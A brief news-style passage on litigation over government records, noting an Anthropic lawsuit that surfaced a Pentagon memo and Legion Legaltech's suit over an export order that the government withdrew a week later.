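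A lawsuit could make some of these records public, as Anthropic's did with the Pentagon's memo. Legion Legaltech sued over the export order on June 23, but the government withdrew the controls a week later and can now argue that the court has nothing left to decide.
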